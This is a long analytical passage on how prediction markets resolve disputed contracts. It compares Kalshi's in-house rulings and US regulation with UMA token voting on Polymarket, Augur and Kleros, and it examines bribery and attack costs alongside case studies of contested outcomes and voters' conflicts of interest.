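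The exception also changes what the price means before Kalshi invokes it. Suppose there is a chance u that Kalshi will fall back on the last price, and that otherwise the contract pays $1 with probability y. If the price q stays steady until the fallback, a buyer can expect to receive uq + (1 − u)y. Setting this equal to q gives q = y for any u below 1. The price is therefore the probability that the contract pays $1 if Kalshi does not use the fallback.

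As an invented example, suppose Khamenei had a 10% chance of dying in office before the deadline, a 5% chance of leaving alive and an 85% chance of staying, so the chance that he would be out was 15%. Kalshi's contract should trade at 5 divided by 90, or about 5.6 cents, because it is a bet on his departure given that he survives. An analyst who took the price as the chance of political change in Iran would have underestimated it by a factor of almost three, even if every trader was well informed and Kalshi followed its rules exactly.

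### Errors and appeals

Both of those contracts were hard to resolve, but in January 2026 Kalshi misgraded several easy ones, on how many games football teams would win that season. The 49ers won 12, but people who had bet on more than 10.5 wins got back only their stake. A Kalshi moderator said the markets had been "erroneously determined early". After the journalist Dustin Gouker's coverage drew more than a million views, Kalshi paid the full $1 per contract.

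Traders who had correctly forecast the audience for the 2025 Oscars complained on the chat service Discord, but Kalshi maintained that its ruling was correct and did not change it.

Shepstone concludes that Kalshi corrects errors only under outside pressure and has no formal arbitration or independent appeal. The first conclusion rests on a handful of public cases, so it would miss any corrections Kalshi made quietly. The second is too strong, because Kalshi's rulebook has a chapter on arbitration panels. But the Appeal Committee hears only disciplinary cases, and Shepstone reports that traders who dispute an answer have only email support and Discord.

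A trader can also go to the CFTC, which has the power to intervene. In July 2026 Kalshi adopted an emergency rule to liquidate trades involving Michigan residents. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended the rule and directed Kalshi to honour the trades. But Law360's *Kalshi Unwound Mich. Trades Before CFTC Order, Court Told* reports that Kalshi had already unwound them under a court order and told the Michigan judge it could not reinstate them. That dispute was about whether the trades could stand. The CFTC did not intervene in the Cardi B case, which was about whether Kalshi had read its own rules correctly.

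### What US law requires

The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on futures and similar contracts, sets core principles for exchanges such as Kalshi. An exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". It must publish accurate information about its rules and contract terms, minimise conflicts of interest in its decisions and provide ways to resolve disputes where appropriate. None of these principles requires someone outside the exchange to decide a contract's outcome.

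The CFTC has mostly applied the manipulation principle to which questions exchanges list. In September 2026 it warned exchanges about contracts on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that exchanges must address the heightened risk of manipulation before listing such contracts.

The agency's main rulemaking of 2026 concerns which contracts an exchange may offer. Under the Act, the CFTC can prohibit event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Its existing Rule 40.11, from 2011, bans contracts "involving" these activities without defining them, as WilmerHale's *10 Takeaways from the CFTC Event Contracts Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) points out. In June the CFTC proposed a replacement in *Prediction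 Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The proposed test, as Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer* explains, is whether settlement depends on something happening in the activity itself.

On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule that amends Rule 40.11 and adds an appendix, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The 2011 text of Rule 40.11 applies until the amended version takes effect.

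The rulemaking therefore uses settlement to classify contracts and leaves exchanges to decide who resolves them. PTG (2026), a group of trading firms, welcomed the June proposal because it reflected the group's view that settlement should rest on objective, verifiable data. That standard covers the evidence but not who should judge it. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that later rules may address the core principles. In November the CFTC finalised a separate rule that covers data reporting and trader identification from January 29, 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*).

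The classification test could keep US exchanges from offering some of the forecasts that governments most want. A contract on whether an AI agent will cause a costly cyberattack depends on a crime taking place, and one on AI-assisted terrorism depends on terrorism. The CFTC could find that such contracts involve a listed activity and are against the public interest.

### One accountable but interested resolver

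One argument for letting an exchange settle its own contracts is accountability. Kalshi files its terms, names its sources and answers to a regulator, so an official who relies on one of its forecasts knows which company settled the contract and under what terms. Kalshi also settles quickly, and it can use its own money to make up for a bad result, as it did after Khamenei's death.

The Massachusetts attorney general, who is suing Kalshi, objects that the same company "writes the rules for the contract" and "determines the basis for settlement". How serious this conflict of interest is depends on what Kalshi stands to gain. Traders bet against each other, so an exchange that earns fees has no direct stake in whether a contract settles Yes or No, and Kalshi's rulebook limits trading by its affiliates. None of the disputed rulings shows Kalshi favouring a position it held.

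Kalshi's other interests are easier to see. Admitting a mistake can mean paying twice, since the wrong side may already have its money. Kalshi can settle any hard question at the last price at no cost, because the two sides' payouts still add up to a dollar. Its regulatory position matters too. Breen describes the death exception as a way to keep a contract from looking like a bet on somebody's death. That is a reasonable aim, but the exception produced a price that few readers would have interpreted correctly.

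Publicity seems to be the strongest check on Kalshi's rulings, which is a problem for AI questions. Football bettors noticed the wrong answers within days, and many people shared their anger. A thinly traded contract on an AI safety rule has few holders to complain if it is settled wrongly, and an official who reads its price may never learn of the error.

Kalshi has begun to strengthen its oversight by setting up an independent advisory committee and advertising jobs for a team to handle sports results and edge cases. But it doesn't publish its reasoning on individual rulings, and traders have no formal way to challenge an answer, so there is no count of disputes to compare with Polymarket's. This leaves outsiders little basis for estimating its error rates, m and f. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* tests language models as resolvers,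 but it can't supply these rates either because it uses Kalshi's own rulings as the correct answers.

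## Bonded proposals and votes by token holders

On Polymarket's international exchange, an outsider backs an answer with money, and the answer stands unless another outsider puts up money against it. If the two sides keep disagreeing, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the answer. The vote is slow, but the project behind the token, also called UMA, reports that 99.8% of requests end without one. Polymarket now uses an automatic price feed for its short-term "up or down" contracts on asset prices, but its other contracts still go through UMA.

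### From a proposal to a payout

A request to the oracle specifies the question's rules, a small reward, the size of the bond and the length of the challenge window. Anyone who thinks the rules support an answer can propose it by depositing a bond, typically $750. Anyone then has two hours to challenge the proposal by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the answer becomes final, and the proposer gets back the bond plus the reward.

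The first challenge resets the question by opening a replacement request, and somebody can then propose an answer again. Only a challenge to this second proposal sends the market to a binding vote. Polymarket's newest contracts keep this sequence, according to OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that audited the code connecting them to UMA. In these contracts, token holders still vote on the first request, but the result does not affect the market, which follows the replacement request.

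Before a binding vote, people on both sides post evidence on UMA's Discord server for one or two days. The vote has two 24-hour phases. Voters submit sealed ballots in the first and reveal them in the second. To vote, people must stake tokens by locking them in UMA's voting contract, and each token counts once. Under the rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, an answer wins if at least 5 million tokens are used to vote and the holders of at least 65% of all staked tokens choose it. Otherwise the question rolls over to the next round, and after four failed rounds voters can delete it.

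Stakers lose 0.1% of their stake each time they miss a vote or vote against the winning answer, and the winners share what the others lose. Suppose that people have staked 20 million tokens and that the holders of 90% of those tokens vote for the winning answer. A losing voter with 10,000 tokens loses 10, while a winning voter with the same stake gains about 1.1. Every staker also earns new tokens at a fixed rate, however they vote.

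Voters can choose Yes, No, an even split (50-50) or "too early". A "too early" result pays nobody and leads to another request. Because the oracle returns numbers, the last two options need codes. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket UMASportsOracle Audit* describes a sports version of the oracle that uses the largest number the program can store for a cancelled game and the smallest for a premature proposal.

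Nechepurenko counted 1,604 challenges among 159,447 proposals. Of those challenges, 1,403 led to a replacement request, 198 (about one in 800 proposals) went to a deciding vote by token holders, and three were still open when his data ended in November 2025. A replacement request typically received a new proposal within 5 to 48 minutes, depending on the software version. The process can repeat, and one question was reset four times.

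A vote takes much longer than a reset. UMA's voting rounds start at midnight UTC, and a dispute must be at least four hours old to enter one. Nechepurenko found a median of 2.8 to 3.7 days between the second challenge and settlement, depending on the version. Polymarket tells traders to expect four to six days for a disputed market.

Much depends on whether anyone challenges a wrong answer. In the example in Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?*, a successful proposer earns $5 and a successful challenger earns $250, taken from the loser's $750 bond. Without a stake in the market, a proposer needs to be more than 99.3% sure (750/755) to expect a profit, and a challenger needs to be more than 75% sure (750/1,000). Someone with no stake who thinks a proposed answer has a 60% chance of being wrong would expect to lose money by challenging it.

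Traders with a position have more reason to challenge an answer. Someone with 10,000 shares that would pay $1 each if the challenge succeeded, and nothing otherwise, can expect to gain by challenging if the chance of success is above about 7%. Someone with 300 such shares needs a chance above about 58%. Both figures ignore the cost of a second challenge. A thinly traded contract may have no holder with a large enough position, so the absence of a dispute is weak evidence that its answer is right.

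### Limiting who may propose

At first anyone could propose an answer. On August 6, 2025, UMA's token holders approved a version that restricts who can propose one, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. The measure they voted on, UMA's *UMIP-189*, let Polymarket change the bond, the challenge window and the set of permitted proposers for its questions.

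The first list had 40 addresses (blockchain accounts). Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist* reports that these addresses had made 96% of proposals in the previous three months, and that 99.7% of their proposals were accurate, compared with 85.8% of everyone else's. At those rates, 10,000 proposals would include about 29 errors from listed addresses and 57 from the others, so the unlisted addresses made roughly two thirds of all errors.

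These figures suggest that removing unlisted proposers could cut errors by up to two thirds. Consistent with this, UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in a first-month comparison. The comparison has no control group, and the mix of questions may have changed that month, but the drop is large enough that the list is a likely cause.

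By November 2025 the list had grown to 177 addresses. Under UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, an address now needs to have made at least five proposals in the past six months, with an accuracy above 95%. The company Risk Labs manages the list and can change the criteria. Polymarket can switch the list off for a particular question, as UMA's *Proposing Programmatically* explains, and newcomers can qualify by answering such questions. Polymarket's documentation still describes proposing as open to anyone, which is true only of those questions.

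The accuracy rule may also discourage people from answering difficult questions. Someone with 19 correct proposals out of 20 is exactly 95% accurate and drops off the list. A contract on whether a law "bans" chatbots carries that risk, while easy sports results carry almost none.

A few addresses make most proposals. On the version of Polymarket's software that uses the restricted oracle, Nechepurenko found that one address made 66% of proposals in September 2025 and 45% in November. In both months, more than 99.7% of first proposals on the settled questions in his sample matched the final answer. Challenges were less concentrated, with 39 addresses making 64 of them in November. One owner can control several addresses, so there may be fewer owners than addresses.

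Staff also have more control than the phrase "token-holder vote" suggests. In the version that OpenZeppelin audited, UMA's team opens each request and chooses the bond and the challenge window, and an authorised party must settle the request before the market can use the answer. According to the audit, Polymarket's administrator or an arbitrator can also resolve a market without UMA, and there is no limit on how long a market can stay unresolved. The older software also had a manual override. Nechepurenko counted ten administrative actions and 17 pauses or flags among 350,703 recorded events, so staff rarely intervened this way.

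### What an attack should cost

When token holders vote on the outcome, a trader could buy enough tokens to make a losing bet win. UMA's answer is that this would cost the trader more than the bet pays, because the tokens would lose value once everyone saw that their holders had approved a false answer. Anyone who withdraws staked tokens must wait a week to receive them, so the trader could not sell before the price fell.

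This argument can be written as an inequality. Let G be the profit on the attacker's bet if the false answer wins, and K what the attacker paid for the bet and loses otherwise. Let X be the number of tokens the attacker votes with, p the price of one token before the attack, d the fraction of that price lost before the attacker can sell, B the bonds at risk, and s the chance that the attack succeeds. The attack pays if

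s(G − dpX) > (1 − s)(K + 0.001pX + B).

The left side is the expected gain from success, minus the loss from the fall in the token's price. The right side is the expected loss from failure, which consists of the bet, the 0.1% voting penalty and the bonds. The formula leaves out the attacker's small share of the honest voters' penalties. An attacker who is certain of success needs only G > dpX.

The penalty is too small to matter much here, at $13,000 for somebody voting with 13 million tokens worth $1 each. Nearly all the protection comes from the fall in the token's price, d. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* states the project's long-standing assumption that the token would fall to zero after a corrupt vote, but says this is "probably not entirely true" because an attacker could sell some tokens first. UMA introduced the one-week wait to make such a sale harder.

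An attacker needs more tokens if they have not already staked. Before the 2023 upgrade, an average of 18 to 20 million tokens took part in each vote. With 20 million staked, a group of existing stakers would need 13 million of them. An outsider would need about 37 million, because their own stake would raise the total, 65% of which must agree. The outsider can wait for a suitable dispute before staking, since UMA accepts new stakes until the sealed-ballot phase ends.

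For much of 2025 the token traded not far from $1, which valued all the tokens in circulation at very roughly $100 million. At three possible prices, an attack that is sure to succeed has to earn more than these amounts:

| Token price | Existing stakers, token falls to zero | Existing stakers, token falls by a fifth | Outsider, token falls to zero | Outsider, token falls by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
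| $0.50 | $6.5 million | $1.3 million | $18.6 million | $3.7 million |
| $1 | $13 million | $2.6 million | $37.1 million | $7.4 million |
| $2 | $26 million | $5.2 million | $74.3 million | $14.9 million |

The largest markets are big enough for these sums to matter. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that traders disputed a contract on a peace deal with Iran in June 2026. The $345 million appears to be trading volume, which counts a share again each time it changes hands, so less money than that was at stake. But suppose an attacker in a market of this size bought 10 million shares of the false answer at 10 cents each. The attacker would pay $1 million for the shares and make a $9 million profit on them if the false answer won. With the token at $1, the attack would be profitable for existing stakers unless the token lost more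 than 69% of its value, and for an outsider unless it lost more than 24%.

UMA can put several disputes into the same voting round, but the token's price falls only once. If the attackers had two such bets, they would make $18 million, and existing stakers would profit even if their tokens became worthless. An attacker could also recover some of the loss by betting against the token on another exchange. Comparing the value of the token with the size of one market therefore overstates the protection.

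An older version of UMA's documentation said explicitly that the cost of buying 51% of the tokens had to exceed the profit from corruption, and that the system could charge fees and use them to buy tokens if the gap became too small. The current explanation relies on the expectation that an attack would lower the token's price. Rahman and colleagues point out that a lower price also makes the next attack cheaper.

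Several practical obstacles make an attack less attractive than it appears in the table. Buying 37 million tokens would push up their price, and the purchases would be visible on the blockchain. A group of existing stakers would have to find each other and keep the plan secret. Polymarket's staff could also override a false result or switch to another oracle, which lowers s. But if traders rely on the staff to step in, their protection comes from the exchange's staff, as it does on Kalshi.

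Blocking a vote takes fewer tokens than winning one. Stakers with just over 35% of the staked tokens can stop any answer from reaching 65%, which keeps everyone's money locked while the question rolls over. With 20 million tokens staked, blocking takes a little over 7 million.

### Voting for what others will choose

UMA pays voters for agreeing with each other because the program that counts the votes has no independent way to check the answer. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on whatever option stands out. If voters cannot collude, the true answer to "Who won the election?" stands out most, so each voter expects the others to choose it and does the same.

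The payments, however, don't depend on which answer is true. A voter who is 80% sure the correct answer is No, but thinks there is a 60% chance that most others will vote Yes, does better by voting Yes. Rahman and colleagues compare this to John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which judges win by picking the face they expect the other judges to pick.

Predicting how other voters will vote and finding the truth lead to the same vote when the rules and the facts are clear, but they can lead to different votes when the wording is open to interpretation. Suppose a contract asks whether an AI agent carried out a cyberattack "autonomously", and investigators report that a person chose the target and the agent did everything else. A careful voter may conclude that the attack was not autonomous, but if most headlines call it autonomous, the voter may expect others to follow the headlines and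 vote Yes.

Sealed ballots stop voters from copying each other's votes, but voters can still read the same Discord discussion beforehand, where a large holder can announce a view. Polymarket's clarifications also give voters an obvious answer to coordinate on, and Polymarket tells voters to take them into account. On an ambiguous question, the staff who write the clarification may influence the result more than any voter does.

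The penalty for missing a vote adds to the problem because it is the same 0.1% as the penalty for losing one. A staker who knows nothing about a question is therefore better off guessing the popular answer than abstaining.

### A bribe that the briber never pays

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, described a way to exploit this kind of voting in his 2015 post *The P + epsilon Attack*. P is the reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount. The attacker promises to pay P plus epsilon to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins.

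Under UMA's rules the promise also has to cover the penalty. For a voter with 10,000 tokens, a bribe of 16 tokens is enough. The table shows what the voter gains or loses if about 90% of the other tokens go to one answer:

| The voter chooses | The true answer wins | The false answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | +1 | −10 |
| False answer, without a bribe | −10 | +1 |
| False answer, with the promised bribe | +6 | +1 |

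The bribe makes a vote for the false answer pay more whichever answer wins. If every voter reasons this way, the false answer wins, and the attacker pays nothing because the bribe is due only if that answer loses. Sealed ballots give little protection, because voters reveal their choices the next day and a program on the blockchain could then check them and pay the bribes automatically.

If enough voters refused the offer, the attacker would have to pay everyone who accepted, but the sum would be too small to be much of a deterrent. The true answer needs 65% of the tokens to win, so holders of at most 35% could collect. With 20 million tokens staked, the attacker would owe at most about 11,200 tokens, or $11,200 at $1 each.

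The fall in the token's price is a better defence, though it works only on some voters. A holder of 10,000 tokens would lose far more from a collapse in the price than the bribe is worth, but one small vote won't prevent the collapse, so the holder may as well take the bribe. A voter with enough tokens to change the result has good reason to refuse. The concentration of UMA's votes in a few wallets therefore helps, although it also makes collusion easier.

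Another defense against bribery is to make the first vote less final, as the older systems Augur and Kleros do. If a bribed vote can be appealed to a larger group, or the community can abandon the people who cast it, voters can't be sure that the majority they join will be the one that counts.

### Augur's growing bonds and its fork

Augur, a prediction market with its own token, REP, opened on Ethereum in 2018. The creator of a market named somebody to report the result. Anyone who disagreed could stake REP on another answer, alone or with others, and that answer became the provisional result once the stake on it was twice the stake on all other answers combined. This required a new bond of 2A − 3S, where A is the total stake so far on all answers and S is the stake already on the challengers' answer.

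The bonds grow quickly. If the first report puts 100 REP on Yes, challengers need 200 on No, then the Yes side needs another 300, and later bonds rise to 600, 1,200, 2,400 and so on. Backers of the final answer take the losing stakes, for a return of up to 50% in the first version. This gives people who know the truth a reason to keep going against a richer opponent.

If a single bond reaches 2.5% of all REP, or about 275,000 tokens, Augur splits. In the example, this happens at the twelfth challenge. Each answer gets its own copy of the system, called a universe, and holders have 60 days to move their tokens to one of them. They cannot move them back. Traders should prefer the universe with true answers because they want correct bets to pay, so tokens in any other universe should become almost worthless.

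Augur's design largely fixes the weakest part of UMA's argument, the assumption that the token's price will fall after a corrupt vote, by locking the attacker's tokens in the universe that accepted the false outcome. A P + epsilon bribe is also much less effective, because winning the vote doesn't give the attacker control of the honest universe, and a voter who goes along with the bribe ends up with tokens that nobody wants.

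This process can be slow and disruptive. Each of the larger bonds opens a week-long round, so a determined dispute could take two months or more to reach a fork and another two to complete it. During a fork, Augur also delays its other unresolved markets. The second version permanently locks any tokens that their owners have not moved in time, so inattentive holders can lose their money. If a question's wording is so ambiguous that two universes attract similar numbers of honest people, the fork produces two answers.

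No dispute went that far during Augur's busiest years, so its main safeguard remained only a threat. Trading on Augur later shrank to a small fraction of Polymarket's. A 2021 offshoot, Augur Turbo, dropped the voting system and took its results from data feeds. Rahman and colleagues treat Augur mainly as an early design that newer markets have moved away from.

### Kleros's random juries

Kleros, which also started on Ethereum in 2018, is an arbitration service that other applications can use. People stake its token, PNK, in a "court" that handles one type of dispute. The system draws jurors from them at random, and those who stake more are more likely to be drawn. A case usually starts with three jurors. Jurors whose votes match the final ruling earn fees and part of the stakes of those whose votes don't.

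Anyone can pay to appeal a Kleros ruling, and each appeal draws a new jury of twice the previous size plus one, so three jurors become seven, then 15, then 31. Kleros rewards and penalises jurors according to the final ruling. A briber who wins the first round therefore has to win every later round too.

An attacker who controls a fifth of the tokens staked in a court has a 10.4% chance of holding a majority of a three-person jury. The chance drops to 3.3% with seven jurors and 0.4% with 15. If the attacker controls 60% of the tokens, larger juries make the attacker more likely to win. Appeals protect against bad luck and minority attackers, but not against someone who controls most of the stake.

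Small juries make Kleros affordable for disputes worth little money, and a briber can't know in advance who the jurors will be. But small juries also make the first ruling less predictable, and each appeal adds cost and delay. Jurors earn more by matching the final ruling, so on an ambiguous question they have to guess how others will read it.

Kleros is still used, though much less than UMA. It has decided more than a thousand disputes since 2018, many of them about entries in online registries, and is the last resort for disputes on Omen, a small prediction market. Rahman and colleagues note that Polymarket could switch from UMA to Kleros fairly easily because its oracle is a separate component.

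Kleros's separate courts are its most useful feature for questions about technology. A court for AI disputes could attract jurors who know the subject, whereas the same UMA voters rule on football, ceasefires and software. But Kleros selects jurors by the tokens they stake and does not test their knowledge, so the expertise of an AI court would depend on who chose to join.

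## Disputed Polymarket rulings and the interests of the voters

The people who vote on UMA's disputes don't need to know anything about the question, and many of them also bet on Polymarket. When a large contract resolves in a way that looks wrong, the losing side often accuses the voters of ruling for their own profit. That suspicion is sometimes reasonable, but in other cases the dispute arose from a vague word in the rules, evidence that came out after the deadline, or an event nobody could confirm.

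### Words with more than one reasonable meaning

In 2025 traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, who had worn military-style clothes since Russia's invasion, would wear a suit before July. The contract drew about $237 million in trading. In late June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers. Some news outlets called this a suit, but other people disagreed. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market first resolved Yes on July 1 and then, after a challenge and UMA's involvement, No. Traders alleged manipulation both times, so the allegations alone are weak evidence of how the voters behaved.

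Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* describes a smaller dispute about who had to sign a ceasefire. Garrick Wilhelm, a trader in British Columbia, bet $567 that Israel and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah would not reach one. Israel then agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government rather than with Hezbollah. UMA's voters decided, with 87% of the vote, that the truce counted, and Wilhelm lost his bet.

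A literal reading can also surprise people who had something larger in mind. A contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by April 30, 2026 traded near zero but resolved Yes after an aircrew rescue. An official who asks that question is probably worried about a ground war. In the Venezuela case, by contrast, bombing the country and capturing its president did not count as an invasion under a narrow reading.

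The largest of these disputes began in June 2026, when the United States and Iran announced an agreement. Polymarket had contracts on a "permanent peace deal". *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* (Chepkova, 2026) explains that, to count, the agreement had to state explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease. Traders who held Yes cited public statements that described a permanent end to military operations. Traders who held No replied that talks were continuing, that nobody had signed a final document and that parts of the agreement were temporary, such as a 60-day reopening of the Strait of Hormuz.

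The contract sensibly asked what the agreement stated, since nobody can check in June whether a peace will last. But without a signed text, voters had to rely on what politicians said about the agreement. Chepkova puts trading at nearly $354 million in one place and more than $345 million in another, possibly because trading continued during the dispute. On June 16 the contracts were still unresolved, and people who bought them that day were betting on how UMA's voters would read the word "permanent".

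### Evidence that comes out after the deadline

Strategy, formerly called MicroStrategy, holds a large reserve of bitcoin that its founder, Michael Saylor, had promised never to sell. Polymarket listed contracts on whether it would sell any by several dates, including May 31, 2026. Each contract was to resolve to Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on the date in its title. The main resolution sources were information from the company and blockchain records, with credible reporting as a fallback.

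On June 1 Strategy disclosed in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31. Somebody had proposed No before traders noticed the filing, according to Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026). The market was still open, and the price of Yes jumped to 81 cents. Polymarket then added a note to the contract: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price of Yes fell to almost zero. Traders challenged the No answer twice, and on June 3 the UMA vote confirmed it.

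Cross sets out the case for Yes in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. The rule set a deadline for the sale but not for its announcement. The company was the first source on the list and had confirmed the sale. Polymarket's policy bars clarifications that change a question's fundamental intent. A trader called willo2, who says he lost $500,000, added that if only evidence from before the deadline counted, the market should have closed on May 31. He suspected that insiders had kept it open so they could sell to newcomers, but the timing was his only evidence.

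According to The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), traders on the other side argued that nobody could have known about the sale when the deadline passed. This reading has a practical advantage, because a market that accepts late evidence can't pay anyone who bet on No until somebody decides that no more evidence is coming. But it needed to be in the rules from the start. Polymarket has also applied it inconsistently. In the dispute that Polymarket Guide describes, the exchange announced just before the vote that information published after the deadline could count.

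The case for Yes looks stronger. The note changed the question from whether the company sold to whether the public knew in time, after people had already traded on the first version. As a result, Yes traded below one cent for a sale that the seller had disclosed to a regulator. A deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence would have prevented the dispute. Questions about AI companies need both dates too, since a developer may report an incident weeks after it happens.

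Published figures for the money involved vary almost threefold, apparently because they cover different contracts. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026), published while the dispute was still open, gives more than $60 million for the May contract. Cross gives $175.2 million for "a market", but the May question was one of a series, so her figure probably includes later-dated contracts. The June and December contracts resolved Yes without a dispute, based on the same sale.

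### A conversation that nobody could confirm

In March 2026, traders had bet about $12 million on a Polymarket contract on whether President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would talk that month. Two weeks into the war between the United States and Iran, a reporter asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about the conflict. "I have," Trump said. Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one.

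*Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), a Barron's investigation, reports what happened next. On the evening of March 29, the price of Yes climbed to 96.5 cents, though no news of a call had come out. A UMA voter with roughly 10% of the vote had announced on Discord that they would vote Yes. Polymarket then stated that there was no "consensus of credible reporting" that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the contract resolved No.

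Both answers were defensible. One participant had said the call took place, but he might have meant an earlier conversation or been speaking loosely, and the other government was silent. The price is harder to defend as a forecast. It rose because one voter declared a preference and fell because the exchange declared its own, while the evidence about the call stayed the same. An official who saw 96.5% on March 29 would have had no way to tell whether the price reflected a voter's preference or news about the two presidents.

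In both the Trump–Xi and Strategy disputes, the exchange published its reading of the rules before the vote ended, and the voters adopted it. This is the expected result when voters have an incentive to agree with each other.

### The Ukraine mineral deal and suspected capture

Another Polymarket contract asked if Ukraine and the Trump administration would reach a signed agreement on minerals. It resolved Yes in March 2025, when the two sides had signed nothing. The contract had about $7 million in trading. The two governments had agreed on a draft in February, which a Yes voter could cite, but the signing fell through and they did not sign an agreement until the end of April.

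According to Yellow, a single wallet cast about 25% of the votes. This is the strongest case for capture, meaning that people with an interest in the answer controlled the ruling. But the wallet could not have won alone, because UMA requires 65% of all staked tokens, so holders of at least another 40% must also have voted Yes. Some may have bet on Yes. Others may have copied the large holder to avoid being on the losing side, which would have let one wallet decide the result without a majority. The published figures don't show how many voters had each motive.

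Polymarket called the case unprecedented and refused to refund anyone. It promised better systems and monitoring, and Yellow credits the episode with prompting UMA to restrict who may propose answers. The restriction doesn't limit who may vote, so a holder with a quarter of the votes still has the same power in a disputed case.

Polymarket has treated other losing traders differently. Devor describes an occasion when it publicly said that UMA had "got this resolution wrong" and refunded traders. Polymarket decides case by case whether to compensate traders for a bad ruling, much as Kalshi did after Khamenei's death.

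### Who votes and what they own

Votes and bets on Polymarket's international exchange are public on a blockchain under pseudonyms. Three news organisations used these records in 2026 to find out who decides disputes.

*The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), linked at least 60% of UMA's active voters over the previous year to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the contract. The ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. The bets on disputed contracts are more serious than the accounts, which are not in themselves a conflict of interest, since people who follow Polymarket closely are the most likely to care about its oracle.

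Devor drew a random sample of 50 contracts that UMA votes had resolved over four months. In 36 of them, some voters had active bets on the contract, and all of these voters voted the way they had bet. In the Trump–Xi contract, two voters had bet on No, and both voted No.

These two results are hard to reconcile, because 36 out of 50 is 72%, more than three times the Wall Street Journal's share. Chance doesn't explain the gap, since a sample with that result implies a true share between about 58% and 83%. The two teams probably linked voters to betting accounts in different ways. Devor used an AI coding tool to query the records, which could have introduced errors. Both figures could also be too low, because a voter can hide a bet by placing it from an unconnected account.

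In Bloomberg's *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions*, Nicole and Pogkas found that nine wallets accounted for roughly half of all the UMA tokens used in Polymarket votes over three years. Some summaries say "more than half", but Cross quotes the original as "roughly half". The nine wallets almost always voted together and almost always won.

If those wallets have a similar share of the tokens staked today, they can't reach 65% without other voters, but they can block any answer they dislike. Their agreement is weaker evidence of a conspiracy than it may seem, because large holders who judged an easy question separately would also vote alike and win. Only close cases could distinguish coordination from independent agreement, and a three-year total mixes them with easy ones. In an older report by DL News, two pseudonymous participants, Kylasa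 and 50-Pence, denied coordinating to influence outcomes and accused other groups of doing so.

Voting power has also been moving towards traders. UMA.rocks, a service that pools votes, lets token holders hand over their voting power in exchange for interest, advertised at about 21% a year. Domer, a well-known professional trader, argued in April 2026 that UMA.rocks had become the largest voter and that Polymarket traders with positions in the disputed markets made its decisions. He bets on these markets himself, so he also has a financial interest in the rulings. But UMA.rocks did remove a prominent member, known as Scout, over allegations of market manipulation. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports that Scout admitted to regularly voting on contracts he had bet on. He defended the practice by saying the alternative was "morons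 with no conflict of interest".

### Why a vote that matches a bet is weak evidence of a wrong ruling

Someone who reads the rules of the Strategy contract and concludes that a late filing doesn't count will buy No and, if asked, vote No, because both follow from the same opinion. Honest and dishonest voters can therefore both cast votes that match their bets.

The matches between voters' bets and their votes are only weak evidence of dishonesty. If an honest voter with a bet votes in line with it 95% of the time and a dishonest one always does, then, counting one such voter in each of Devor's 36 contracts, the chance of 36 matches is about 16% (0.95 to the power of 36) if every voter is honest and 100% if every voter is dishonest. That makes the finding about six times as likely under dishonesty, which should raise a reader's suspicion somewhat. If honest voters match their bets 99% of the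 time, the finding is only 1.4 times as likely under dishonesty. Both percentages are guesses, and nobody has measured the real rate.

More useful evidence would come from voters who bought one side early and then saw the facts turn against them. An honest voter in that position should sometimes vote for the answer that loses them money. The timing of a purchase also matters, because a voter who buys shares after deciding how to vote is trading on private knowledge of their own ballot, which is unfair to other traders even if the ballot is correct.

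UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, gave Devor a different defence, that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". Anyone can test this claim by removing those votes and counting again. In Wilhelm's ceasefire case, 87% of the vote went to Yes. If all staked tokens voted, removing the Yes voters who had bet on Yes would have pushed the result below the 65% threshold only if they held about 63% of the tokens. In a vote that ended at 70%, they would need only about 14%. Lambur is probably right about lopsided votes, but Devor's article doesn't include a recount, and Lambur speaks for the project under criticism.

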